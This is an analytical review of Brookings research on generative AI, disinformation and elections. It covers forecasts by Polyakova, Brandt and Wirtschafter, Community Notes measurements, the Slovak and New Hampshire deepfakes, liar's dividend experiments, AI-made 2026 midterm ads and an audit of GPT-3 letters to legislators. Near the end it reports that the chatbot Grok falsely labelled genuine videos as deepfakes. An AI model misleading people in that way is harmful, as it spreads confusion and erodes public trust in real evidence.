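# Brookings research on AI, disinformation, elections and democracy

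## The Brookings authors and the risks they foresaw

The Brookings Institution is a think tank in Washington that describes itself as nonpartisan. Since at least 2018, its scholars have written about how artificial intelligence might affect elections and public debate, and how authoritarian governments, especially those of Russia and China, use digital technology. Much of this work comes from its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which Brookings (2025) dates to 2018. The initiative links research centres across the institution, and Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists seven, including one on security and technology and one on China. Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute, became the initiative's director in March 2025.

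Two of its scholars, Jessica Brandt and Valerie Wirtschafter, wrote most of the work on elections. Brandt first worked at Brookings from 2013 to 2019 and returned in 2021 as the initiative's policy director, according to her curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*. She studied foreign interference. She has since left, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) identifies her as a fellow there and a former head of the US intelligence office on foreign influence. Wirtschafter, a political scientist, started as a senior data analyst and is now a fellow. Her profile, Brookings' *Valerie Wirtschafter*, describes studies that use data from social media, search engines and podcasts. In 2022 the two wrote several pieces together on Russian and Chinese propaganda.

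These views are the authors' own and not a Brookings position, as Brookings (2023) stated in a notice under Brandt's Senate testimony and states under its other publications. Brookings gets its money from foundations, companies, governments, individuals and an endowment. In her January 2024 Brookings report, *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, Wirtschafter disclosed that Meta, the owner of Facebook, supports the institution, and added that Meta had no part in the work. The disclosure matters because the report criticized Meta's policy on manipulated media for covering video but not audio.

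### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI that powers chatbots and is trained on text. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered by AI, of something that did not happen. Brandt also uses "shallowfake" for a cruder fake that needs no AI, such as a video of the politician Nancy Pelosi slowed down until she seems drunk.

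Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the intent. An influence operation is an organised, often concealed, effort to shape opinion or behaviour in a target society. It may use disinformation, hacking, or true material that suits the operator. Influence operations work well in a data void, a subject on which searches return little reliable material and poor sources fill the results.

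Developers have two main ways to mark what their systems make. Watermarking builds a pattern into AI output that software can later recognise. Content provenance is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it; Wirtschafter likens it to a nutrition label. Researchers often rely on Community Notes, the programme on X in which users write context for posts. X shows a note only when raters with differing views find it helpful. Researchers also run audit studies, sending controlled inputs to people or systems and recording the responses.

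The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. It grows as convincing fakes become common, because voters who know that software can clone a voice have a reason to doubt every recording. A politician caught on tape can appeal to that doubt even when no fake exists. In the Brookings podcast interview *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?* (2024), Wirtschafter called this the most important way AI matters to elections, saying that public awareness of the technology gives people "permission to deny the truth". She had already pointed to old, genuine clips of Donald Trump that people relabelled as AI-generated. She also cited a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a politician when a true scandal was cast as misinformation. That finding supports the claim that denial benefits politicians, but it doesn't establish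 how much deepfakes increase the benefit.

### The early work on Russia and China

Brookings' concern with AI grew out of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. In *The Future of Political Warfare*, Polyakova and Boyer (2018) argued that the cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns of 2016 were "already yesterday's game" and that AI would change political warfare. Alina Polyakova, then a Brookings fellow, developed the idea later in 2018 in Brookings' *Weapons of the weak*.

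Polyakova's argument starts from Russian weakness. Russia had less than 2 per cent of world output, and by the estimates she cited, its government spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the US Defense Department alone spent $7.4 billion on AI and related fields. She argued that Russia would therefore adapt tools that companies had already built for advertisers and ordinary users, rather than invent its own, and use them against richer rivals, as it had in 2016. She put the known cost of the 2016 operation at around $4 million. The largest item was about $3 million over two years for the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. Facebook advertisements cost about $100,000. The agency's content reached 125 million Americans on Facebook, which she considered a high return, but reach is a poor measure of return because people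 can scroll past a post without changing their views or votes.

Polyakova then named three developments that would make such operations worse. Together, she wrote, they would mean that "the line between fact and fiction will cease to exist". Deepfakes would become cheap to make, and video can spread among people who cannot read, through encrypted apps that nobody monitors. Software that recognises and imitates emotion could gain an official's trust and draw out secrets without hacking an account. And the advertising industry's targeting tools could be used to find the districts where a discouraging message would do most harm.

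In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole (2019) widened the subject from disinformation to control in general. They defined digital authoritarianism as the use of digital technology by authoritarian regimes to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. They described two models. China's is expensive and thorough. It combines a censored internet with dense networks of cameras and facial recognition, and the government has used it most harshly against the Uighurs of Xinjiang, where police scan eyes and collect DNA at checkpoints. Chinese firms sell parts of the system abroad. Polyakova and Meserole counted at least 18 countries with Chinese surveillance equipment and 36 governments whose officials had attended Chinese training on "new media" or "information management". In Ecuador, footage from 4,300 cameras went to the intelligence services.

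Russia's model is cheaper than China's but controls information less tightly. Internet providers must install equipment that copies all traffic to the security service, and the government also relies heavily on vague laws and intimidation. In 2018 the regulator tried and failed to block the messaging app Telegram, cutting off at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupting banks and transport. Polyakova and Meserole nonetheless expected Russia's model to spread more widely in the long run, because far more governments have resources like Russia's than like China's. Abroad, Russia also used disinformation to divide other societies, whereas China mostly promoted a favorable image of itself.

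Later scholarship backs part of this. Howells and Henry (2021), in *Varieties of digital authoritarianism*, found Russia's internet controls less comprehensive and consistent than China's, but agreed that other states might find components of the Russian system easier to import. The word "exporting" is more open to dispute. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argued that selling surveillance technology differs from campaigning to remake other countries, and that local politics determines who buys the technology and how they use it. The figures in the 2019 brief fit either reading, because they count buyers and trainees but don't distinguish governments that Beijing persuaded from those that already wanted to spy on their opponents.

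### Brandt's four risks

AI in the 2019 brief mostly means facial recognition. By the time Brandt addressed the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 8 November 2023, ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year, and concern had shifted to the text and fakes that AI could produce. The forum was a series of meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held to prepare legislation. Brandt (2023), in *Statement of Jessica Brandt*, began from a premise close to Polyakova's, that democracies and authoritarian states are in a long contest and information is one of its main arenas. She said autocrats could use generative AI to sway opinion in the societies they target, deepen divisions there, or persuade people that no objective truth exists. She then set out four overlapping risks.

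The first risk was deepfakes. A foreign state might release a forged recording just before a vote, as an "October surprise", or place automated calls that give voters wrong polling instructions. Brandt thought journalists and election officials were targets as well as candidates. In an autumn 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, *AI’s Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt*, she explained that the press would expose a fake of a presidential candidate very quickly, but a "leaked" call in which a local official seems to admit fraud could circulate for longer, with many accounts promoting it. Automated calls that respond to a voter's concerns in real time seemed more novel to her. Open debate breaks down when voters are persuaded this way, because candidates cannot rebut arguments they never hear.

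Brandt's next concern was that an LLM can write thousands of messages that make the same point in different words. Sent to members of Congress, they would look like a wave of public feeling, and representatives who want to follow their voters would either act on fabricated opinion or stop trusting their mail. LLMs could also fill state media outlets and their disguised websites with long articles, work for which Russia had previously hired unsuspecting freelance journalists. Brandt's research with colleagues on Russian and Chinese state media in search results suggested to her that publishing new material in bulk was already effective. Varied wording also makes the source harder to identify, because many detection systems look for accounts that repeat the same text.

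The third risk is personalisation, which is possible because each message costs little to produce. A propagandist can try out many versions and spread only the one people respond to, a method marketers call A/B testing. Generated text and voices could also improve phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords. Phishing led to the theft and release of Democratic emails in 2016, which Brandt considered arguably the most consequential part of the Russian operation. Congressional campaigns are often small and newly formed, with little to spend on security.

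In the interview, she called the last risk, doubt that objective truth exists, the most important. Such doubt can arise even if no fake deceives anyone. People had already dismissed real photographs of the war between Israel and Hamas because they might be AI-generated, and chatbots that invent sources add to the confusion. In her view, this doubt harms democracies more than autocracies, because citizens of a democracy must agree on some facts to govern themselves, while an autocrat gains when people conclude that every government lies.

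Brandt expected Russia and China to draw on this list differently because they want different things. She sees Russia as a declining power that makes up for weakness by disrupting its rivals. It isn't trying to win Americans over, and it hardly minds being caught because exposure makes it look important, so flooding congressional inboxes would suit it. China is a rising power with a reputation to protect, so she thought it more likely to invent crowds of online personas who agree with Beijing, for example about Xinjiang. China's operations had often failed because it misread foreign audiences. Cheap message testing might therefore help it more than it helps Russia, which already reads those audiences well.

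Her interviewer, James Lindsay, objected that China had interfered in politics in Canada and Australia. Brandt accepted both examples and described a subtler practice of offering inducements and co-opting politicians. The exchange shows that the contrast is a loose one, since it concerns typical aims and a government can depart from them when the stakes change. Brandt told Lindsay that "all of this is conjecture", and in her Senate statement she called any forecast in the field "inherently conjectural".

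### Wirtschafter's five threats

Two months later, Wirtschafter's Brookings report covered many of the same risks. Wirtschafter grouped them by the part of the democratic process they would harm, whereas Brandt had grouped them mainly by what the technology can do. Wirtschafter also included domestic actors as well as foreign ones.

| Threat | How generative AI could add to it | Nearest of Brandt's risks |
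|---|---|---|
| False consensus on an issue | Differently worded posts from invented people with generated faces, free of the old grammatical slips | Volume of text |
| Weaker government responsiveness | Floods of records requests, each slightly different, so that officials cannot answer them together | Volume of text |
| Swayed opinion and deeper division | Cloned voices, and articles in minority languages that have little good election coverage | Deepfakes, personalised persuasion |
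| Deceived or demobilised voters | Calls like the one in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary | Deepfakes |
| Distrust of elections | Forged evidence of rigging, such as the suspect audio that spread in Slovakia two days before its 2023 election | Deepfakes, doubt about truth |

Wirtschafter put more weight than Brandt did on where a fake appears. National reporters quickly exposed the fake Biden call, but a similar call in a town with no newspaper, or in a country without a free press, might go unchallenged. She also treated the fake as only part of the problem, since platforms' algorithms and moderators determine how many people see it.

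Both authors cautioned that generative AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones. Brandt went further, asking why anyone would use AI to misdirect voters when a simpler recording, or a real one taken out of context, would probably work as well. Wirtschafter agreed in June 2024 that the tools were "not exactly necessary".

The question applies most to the single forged clip, the scenario that got the most attention, because an editor can produce the same scandal for free with an old video and a false caption. It applies less to the other risks, because no simple trick lets one person hold ten thousand different conversations or write ten thousand distinct letters in fluent English. Wirtschafter added that AI lowers the skill and language barriers that used to keep some actors out. If these arguments are right, AI should matter least for single spectacular fakes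 and most for text and conversations that few outsiders notice, where researchers will also have the most trouble finding it.

### What such forecasts can show

Brandt and Wirtschafter reasoned from what the tools could do and what known actors had done before. This approach helps identify which uses are possible and who would want them, and it gives researchers something to look for, such as varied letters in official inboxes or invented admirers of Beijing. It is a poor basis for predicting how often any of this will happen. Neither author attached a probability or a date to a risk, and almost no outcome would disprove a claim that something "could" occur.

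The 2024 elections count against the predictions of catastrophe. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects many people had predicted did not arrive and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Wirtschafter herself wrote in Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) that AI content had not derailed the 2024 elections, though it has since become more common. This evidence barely weakens the milder claim that AI aggravates old problems, which is compatible with both a quiet year and a bad one. Polyakova's 2018 paper made riskier predictions. She was right that the tools would become cheap and easy to use, but her sentence about fact and fiction went well beyond what happened in 2024.

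The largest gap is between making propaganda and changing minds. Under her third heading in the Senate, Brandt went from "more personalized" to "therefore more persuasive". This assumes that personalization helps persuade voters, a question on which her expertise in Russian and Chinese strategy is of little help. Three years later, DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepted that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but left open whether those campaigns move public opinion.

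## How much AI-made content circulates

Wirtschafter also tried to measure how often AI fakes appear, which is difficult because social media companies give researchers little data. But X publishes the text of its Community Notes, including those that never appear under a post. For her January 2024 Brookings report, she searched that text for terms such as "deepfake", "Midjourney" (an image generator), "generated", "AI" and the Spanish for "artificial intelligence". She then calculated the share of all notes that contained any of these terms. This is only a rough guide to AI's share of misleading posts, since it reflects what volunteers chose to comment on.

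AI terms appeared in a little over 1 per cent of more than 300,000 notes from the previous year. That is more than 3,000 notes, or eight or nine a day across the platform. Wirtschafter's second count used about 1,300 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The fact-check mentioned AI in 6 per cent of them, or about 78. Wirtschafter thought both figures were probably too low, because volunteers and fact-checkers can review only a limited amount of content, but neither was evidence of a large volume of AI-made content. Old or miscaptioned pictures still accounted for most of the misleading content.

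She checked her list of search terms by reading 200 posts that the search had set aside as unrelated to AI, and found no terms to add. This is a weak check because notes about AI are so rare. Even if the search had missed as many as it found, a sample of 200 would contain only about two of the missed notes.

### The Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, false footage of the war soon spread across social media. It appeared to show huge explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranian missiles hitting American warships, and satellite views of wrecked bases in the Gulf. Some clips came from Ukraine or video games, and others were entirely AI-made. For a 2026 Brookings study, Wirtschafter again searched Community Notes for AI terms. Notes containing them made up 1.5 per cent of the total around the US election of November 2024, and 7 to 8 per cent for about two months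 in early 2026. Volunteers wrote more than 5,000 such notes in the first weeks of the war, more than her earlier search had found in a year.

The war explains only part of the increase. The share of notes mentioning AI was already rising when the war began, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Even at its peak, the share was below 10%.

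Wirtschafter saw it as new that a government at war had made AI fakes part of its war effort. Like Polyakova's argument about Russia, her explanation starts from weakness. Iran could not match the American and Israeli forces, so it had reason to feign strength and exaggerate the damage it had done. It also needed to outlast the Trump administration's willingness to fight. Trump had campaigned on ending "forever wars", his supporters were beginning to divide, and each apparent American loss might turn more of the public against the war. AI made such material cheaper and faster to produce. She cited a report that traced one deepfake campaign to the Iranian government through identical videos and captions, matching hashtags and synchronised posting times.

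This is a plausible account of motive, and the report she cited is evidence of at least one state campaign. But the count of notes doesn't measure how much of the false footage came from Tehran, because a note is about a post, not who paid for it. X also shares revenue with users based on how many people see their posts, so someone with no interest in Iran could earn money by inventing a missile strike. Wirtschafter herself described this incentive.

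### Testing the measure

A note that mentions AI doesn't prove that anyone used AI. The volunteer may be mistaken, or may be calling a real video fake because it is unwelcome. Wirtschafter thought some of this was probably happening during the war. Her two lists of terms also differ. The 2026 list, which she compiled with help from the chatbot Claude, leaves out the Spanish terms and the bare word "generated". It adds "bot" and "bots", which would pick up complaints about automated accounts, and product names such as "Gemini" and "Palm" that have other meanings.

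Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) provide a way to estimate the error in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They collected about 150,000 notes on misleading images and videos, written up to January 2026. They sorted the posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated, using keywords and an AI model that took the post, the picture and the note as input. About 40 per cent of the notes on AI-generated images never mentioned AI, while 2 to 3 per cent of the notes on other misleading images did. Some of those mentions were links to a chatbot's answer that the volunteer offered as evidence.

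Given these rates and the number of images in each category, a search for AI terms would pick out about 12 per cent of the image notes, although AI-generated images accounted for about 16 per cent. For videos the figures are roughly 9 and 13 per cent. Missed cases outnumber false alarms, so a keyword search gives too low a figure overall. The shortfall may be larger, because Chrysidis and colleagues used keywords to help decide which images were AI-generated.

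The choice of notes affects the estimate even more than the choice of search terms. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, 2025) used only notes that raters had found helpful, and had a language model read each one. They classed 6,024 of 82,076 misleading posts between January 2023 and January 2025 as AI-generated, or 7.33 per cent. Wirtschafter's figures for the same period are between 1 and 1.5 per cent. Part of the gap exists because raters agree more readily about AI fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that 36 per cent of AI-generated videos received a note on which raters reached a verdict, against about 30 per cent of other misleading videos. That difference is far too small to explain a fivefold gap. A language model can also recognise wording that a list of terms misses, but it is unclear how much this adds.

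No single percentage can therefore measure how much AI fakery is on X, and Wirtschafter's January 2024 figure shouldn't be compared with her 2026 one because the lists differ. The rise from 1.5 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent is more reliable because both figures come from the later study. Even if every AI mention in late 2024 was a false alarm and such errors stayed equally common, at least 5.5 percentage points of the 2026 share would still be new. Growing use of chatbots to check posts could account for some of that, but specific AI products appeared in only about 1 per cent of the notes on miscaptioned images. Using a different method, Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated material had risen steadily and that the rise had recently sped up, especially for video. Miscaptioned pictures and clips remained the largest category.

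Counting posts understates how many people see the fakes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, AI-generated posts received on average 40 per cent more views than other misleading posts, so they made up about 7 per cent of posts but 10 per cent of views. Many of them were probably jokes. A model rated 77 per cent of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, against 62 per cent of the rest, and the AI-generated posts were about twice as likely to be entertainment.

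All these counts cover one platform, and they capture AI-generated pictures much better than text. About 87 per cent of the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues identified contained an image, video or animation. Volunteers may notice a visual error such as a hand with six fingers, but LLM-written text has no comparable defect. The counts are therefore a fairly good test of the forecasts about deepfakes, but they provide little evidence about the forecasts of mass-produced letters, articles and personas, where AI had the larger advantage.

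### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Argentina

Even if fakes make up a small share of content, one released at the right moment could do great damage. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Thousands of people shared it, including a former member of parliament. Fact-checkers soon pointed to odd phrasing and unnatural sound, but Slovak law requires the media and politicians to keep silent about the campaign during its last 48 hours, so the correction did not spread well.

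Nobody has shown that the clip changed the election result, though Šimečka's party lost to a pro-Russian rival and Wirtschafter wrote that the interference "upended" the election. Simon and Altay call the clip's effect unclear and point to distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia, which could explain both the outcome and the clip's popularity. The case does show that someone spreading a fake can exploit the legally required silence before a vote.

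The fake Biden call in New Hampshire in January 2024 went unchallenged for less time. A cloned voice told Democrats to skip the primary and save their votes for November. Reporters exposed it quickly, and the Federal Communications Commission declared it illegal. By June, when Wirtschafter discussed the case on the Brookings podcast, the commission had proposed a fine of about $6 million.

In Argentina, there was a dispute over whether recordings of a politician were fake. They appeared a few days before the first round of the 2023 presidential election, and in them Carlos Melconian, the candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to speak crudely about women and offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich said that someone might have made them with "voices and artificial intelligence", and attacked the journalist who had released them. Melconian at first kept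 quiet, then declined to deny that the voice was his, saying, "Even if it were me, what does this say? Nothing."

When Wirtschafter wrote about the case in January 2024, nobody had established whether the recordings were genuine. Bullrich may have been right that they were fake, so the case is an uncertain example of the liar's dividend, which requires the evidence to be genuine.

### Does crying "deepfake" work?

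In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told Brookings readers about their research on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation. The three political scientists ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants read about the scandal, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. Participants were then randomly shown either no reply from the politician or a false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support,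 defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the scandal was reported in writing, the politician's lie about it raised support across the experiments, by 0.17 standard deviations for the version about uncertainty and by 0.21 for the version that blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, against 32 to 34 per cent of those who read either version. Even people from the other party became more favourable to the politician. Trust in the media generally didn't fall, and it isn't clear that participants stopped believing the scandal.

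Video was much harder to deny. In three of four tests, calling the clip a deepfake did not measurably raise support. In the fourth, in November 2022, a denial that also blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes than in 2021, and an election had just strengthened party loyalties, so either could be the reason.

These results support the idea that politicians can benefit from crying "fake", but give much less support to Wirtschafter's stronger view that this is the most important way AI affects elections. The claim worked best against written stories, which people can invent without AI, and mostly failed against video, where AI is the natural excuse. A separate experiment found that alleging misinformation was at least as effective as a plain denial, which leaves open whether the allegation adds anything to a denial. However, the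 last experiments took place in the month ChatGPT appeared, and the public has since seen far better fakes. The researchers also did not test audio, the medium of the Argentine scandal.

### Two Brookings accounts of 2024

Wirtschafter's conclusion that AI had not derailed the 2024 elections seems at odds with *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024), which her Brookings colleague Darrell West wrote two days after the US vote. West accepted that inflation, immigration and cultural issues had helped Donald Trump win, but argued that organised falsehoods had also shaped how voters saw the candidates. His examples included the story that immigrants were eating cats and dogs, a fake picture of Kamala Harris embracing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a Russian-made video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who said he had voted in two Georgia counties. He wrote that such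 stories succeeded because candidates repeated them, influencers passed them on and news organisations covered them.

The two accounts are mostly about different things. West's subject was disinformation of every kind, and AI appears in his argument as a tool that makes it easier to produce. The story about cats and dogs needed no software, only a candidate willing to repeat it. On AI itself, the counts that Simon and Altay gathered from the 2024 elections favour Wirtschafter:

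| What people examined | Share that was AI-made |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1%, or fewer than two dozen |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during the year's elections | Under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35%, or about 23 |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| US election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

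The studies behind these figures define AI content differently and can count only the fakes that people recognise. Still, the figures are all low, across several countries and kinds of media. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the elections but not subtler ones.

West's larger claim, that disinformation changed how people saw the candidates, is harder to judge. He pointed out that voters thought worse of the economy, crime and the border than official statistics warranted, but that gap doesn't show where their beliefs came from. People may dislike the economy because they resent high prices, and Republicans may distrust a Democratic administration's record, without having read anything false. Simon and Altay agree with West that politicians' own lies mattered more than AI, but they doubt that persuasion is easy. They cite a review of 40 field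 experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in US general elections at zero. Those experiments tested ordinary campaigning. A rumour that a presidential candidate repeats in a televised debate reaches far more people, and researchers can't randomly assign who hears it.

### The 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, American campaigns and their allies were openly paying to show AI-made material. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of advertisements made or enhanced with AI in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. It had found 33 such advertisements, 20 of which had appeared since the start of April. By 4 September the count was at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on showing them, according to the group's *Majority of Ads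 and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In mid-October the count passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), and spending reached $137 million.

Advertising always increases as an election approaches, so these totals don't measure how fast campaigns adopted AI. They are also too low, because the group finds the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own viewing, and will miss any that use AI discreetly. In May, 48 per cent of the advertisements disclosed their use of AI, and by October most did not. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), who direct the project, blamed a patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure.

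Republican campaigns and their allies made 70 per cent of the AI-generated advertisements in May and more than 80 per cent by October. That month the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), described how the advertisements placed opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Some also used AI to make an opponent appear to speak. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico spoke of reckoning with "my whiteness, my masculinity". Both parties had used AI in the Texas primaries.

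The early Brookings forecasts focused on hidden operators and last-minute forgeries. A paid advertisement usually has a known sponsor and runs for days or weeks, so its target has time to respond. A Slovak politician targeted by a forgery could not respond because of a legally required silence. Wirtschafter hoped in January 2024 that AI might help poorly funded campaigns compete, but the sums spent in 2026 show that well-funded groups found it useful too.

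It is unknown whether the advertisements changed votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen. Field experiments on campaign advertising suggest that the average effect would be small, but they predate advertisements in which a candidate appears to condemn himself in his own voice.

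## Tests of legislators, search engines and chatbots

Counts of AI content mostly miss machine-written text. Audit studies can test it because the researchers choose the inputs and know which ones a machine wrote. If they assign the inputs at random, they can also conclude that the inputs caused any difference in the responses. But an audit can't show how often officials receive machine-written letters outside the study, or how often people ask a search engine or chatbot the same questions.

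### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether an LLM could pass for many different constituents, the danger that Brandt later described to the Senate. Kreps is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings. The two had in mind a precedent from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality. One campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student on the other side used a script to submit 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, but an LLM can word every comment differently.

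Kreps and Kriner described an experiment on state legislators in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. The researchers gave 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, to GPT-3, which was OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time. It produced 100 new letters for each position, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators under invented names, alternating between student letters and GPT-3's.

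Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the student letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI letters, so the AI letters received about 11 per cent fewer replies. If half the letters were of each kind, that is roughly 2,500 replies instead of 2,800. The difference is too large to be chance, but a propagandist could make up for it by sending 12 or 13 per cent more letters at almost no cost.

The gap between GPT-3's letters and the students' varied by issue. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. On education, the AI letters did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they did worse by about 4 percentage points. Kreps and Kriner described this as "only 4%", but measured against an overall reply rate of 17.3 per cent, it means losing nearly a quarter of the replies.

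Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. Researchers who study discrimination use a similar measure when they write to legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. But a legislator can reply politely without believing the letter or changing a vote. One AI letter in favour of gun rights came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reported that a legislator wrote back agreeing about guns, asking whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, and requesting a meeting. The reply counts as a success for GPT-3, although the legislator had noticed the mistake. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since more than four-fifths of the student letters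 went unanswered too.

The comparison has another limit. Students at one university wrote the human letters for use across the country, so those letters were not from constituents either. Some legislators later told the researchers that they spot fakes by the lack of local detail, or know their small districts well enough to recognise an unfamiliar name. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could nearly replace a team of hired writers, but not that its letters would do as well as real letters from the district.

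GPT-3 is many generations old, and newer models seldom make mistakes like the one about Rebecca. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that an operator could also take names from a voter database, which would remove one of the clues that legislators relied on. Both changes make a fake letter harder to detect, but officials have also had years to become suspicious of their email, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to how many replies AI letters would get now.

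### Chinese state media in search results

Search engines are useful to propagandists because people trust them and use them to check what they have heard elsewhere. *Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022) measured how often search engines lead to Chinese state media. Wirtschafter was one of the five authors, and Brookings published the study with the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund. The team chose seven search terms about Xinjiang and five about the origins of Covid-19. Every day from 1 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, they recorded the first page of results from each of five services (the top ten results for YouTube). They used private browsing so that past searches would not affect the results, and checked each source against a list of Chinese state outlets.

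| Service | Top results from Chinese state media | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 3,568 of 14,160 | 25% |
| Google News | 3,525 of 14,310 | 25% |
| Bing News | 2,260 of 12,477 | 18% |
| Google Search | 1,076 of 13,255 | 8% |
| Bing Search | 762 of 15,840 | 5% |

In an accompanying article for Brookings, Brandt and Wirtschafter reported that 21.5 per cent of top results came from Chinese state media, a figure that covers only Google News and Bing News. The share was 16 per cent across all five services and about 6 per cent in ordinary web searches, which people use far more than news searches.

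The choice of terms also raised the figures. Two of the twelve, "Xinjiang debunked" and "Xinjiang terrorism", are phrases that Chinese outlets promote, and they produced 45 per cent of the state media results. Without them, the overall share falls from 16 per cent to between 10 and 11. Few people would type "Xinjiang debunked" unless they had already heard the Chinese government's version.

The results for neutral words are therefore more informative. A search for "Xinjiang" alone returned at least one state outlet on 106 of the 120 days in the news services and on 118 days on YouTube, but never in ordinary web search. A search for "Uyghur" returned almost no state outlets on any service. A reader's chance of seeing state media thus depended heavily on the service and the search term.

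Brandt and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to how search engines rank pages. An engine collects pages, indexes them by features such as keywords, and sorts them by qualities that include relevance, authority and freshness. News services give particular weight to freshness. Independent journalists write about a subject when something happens. State outlets, which don't need a paywall, can publish on the same subject every week whether or not there is news, so they often have the newest article on a quiet day.

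Two of the Covid terms show the difference between this advantage and a true data void. Unit 731 was a Japanese biological weapons unit in the Second World War. Chinese outlets connected it with an American laboratory at Fort Detrick to suggest that Covid began there. Historians and journalists have written a great deal about the unit, and web searches for it never returned state media. News searches returned state media every day, because the recent articles came from Chinese outlets. The results for "EVALI virologist" were the opposite. EVALI is a lung injury caused by vaping, and Chinese outlets tried to link it to American virus research. Hardly anyone else had written about the two together, so web searches returned state media on 111 days, while news searches returned it on only two.

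The totals are probably too low because they exclude reprinted articles and videos by influencers with links to Beijing. Brandt and colleagues found 19 outlets outside China that had reprinted state media articles word for word, and counting these reprints would add nearly 10 per cent. One reprint, in the *Helsinki Times*, appeared in web searches for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of 120 days. On YouTube, counting the influencers' videos would add 27 per cent.

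The study recorded where articles came from, not whether they were false, so an accurate report from a state news agency counted the same as a conspiracy theory. It also measured what a search would return, not how many people searched. One state television video about Fort Detrick was YouTube's top result for that term 78 times, yet it had fewer than 27,000 views. Brandt and colleagues also couldn't tell whether Chinese outlets deliberately targeted these search terms or simply benefited from publishing so much.

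### Chatbots and Russian propaganda

Chatbots that search the web can pick up the same pages as a search engine, but they combine them into a single answer. In her 2026 article on Iran for Brookings, Wirtschafter described chatbots as new layers in the information ecosystem, because they are now built into search engines and social media and many people ask them first. They may struggle to keep up with events. She cites Grok, the chatbot on X, which flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes during the war. The warnings caused confusion and fed rumours about where he was, an effect similar to the liar's dividend, although it didn't require a politician to lie.

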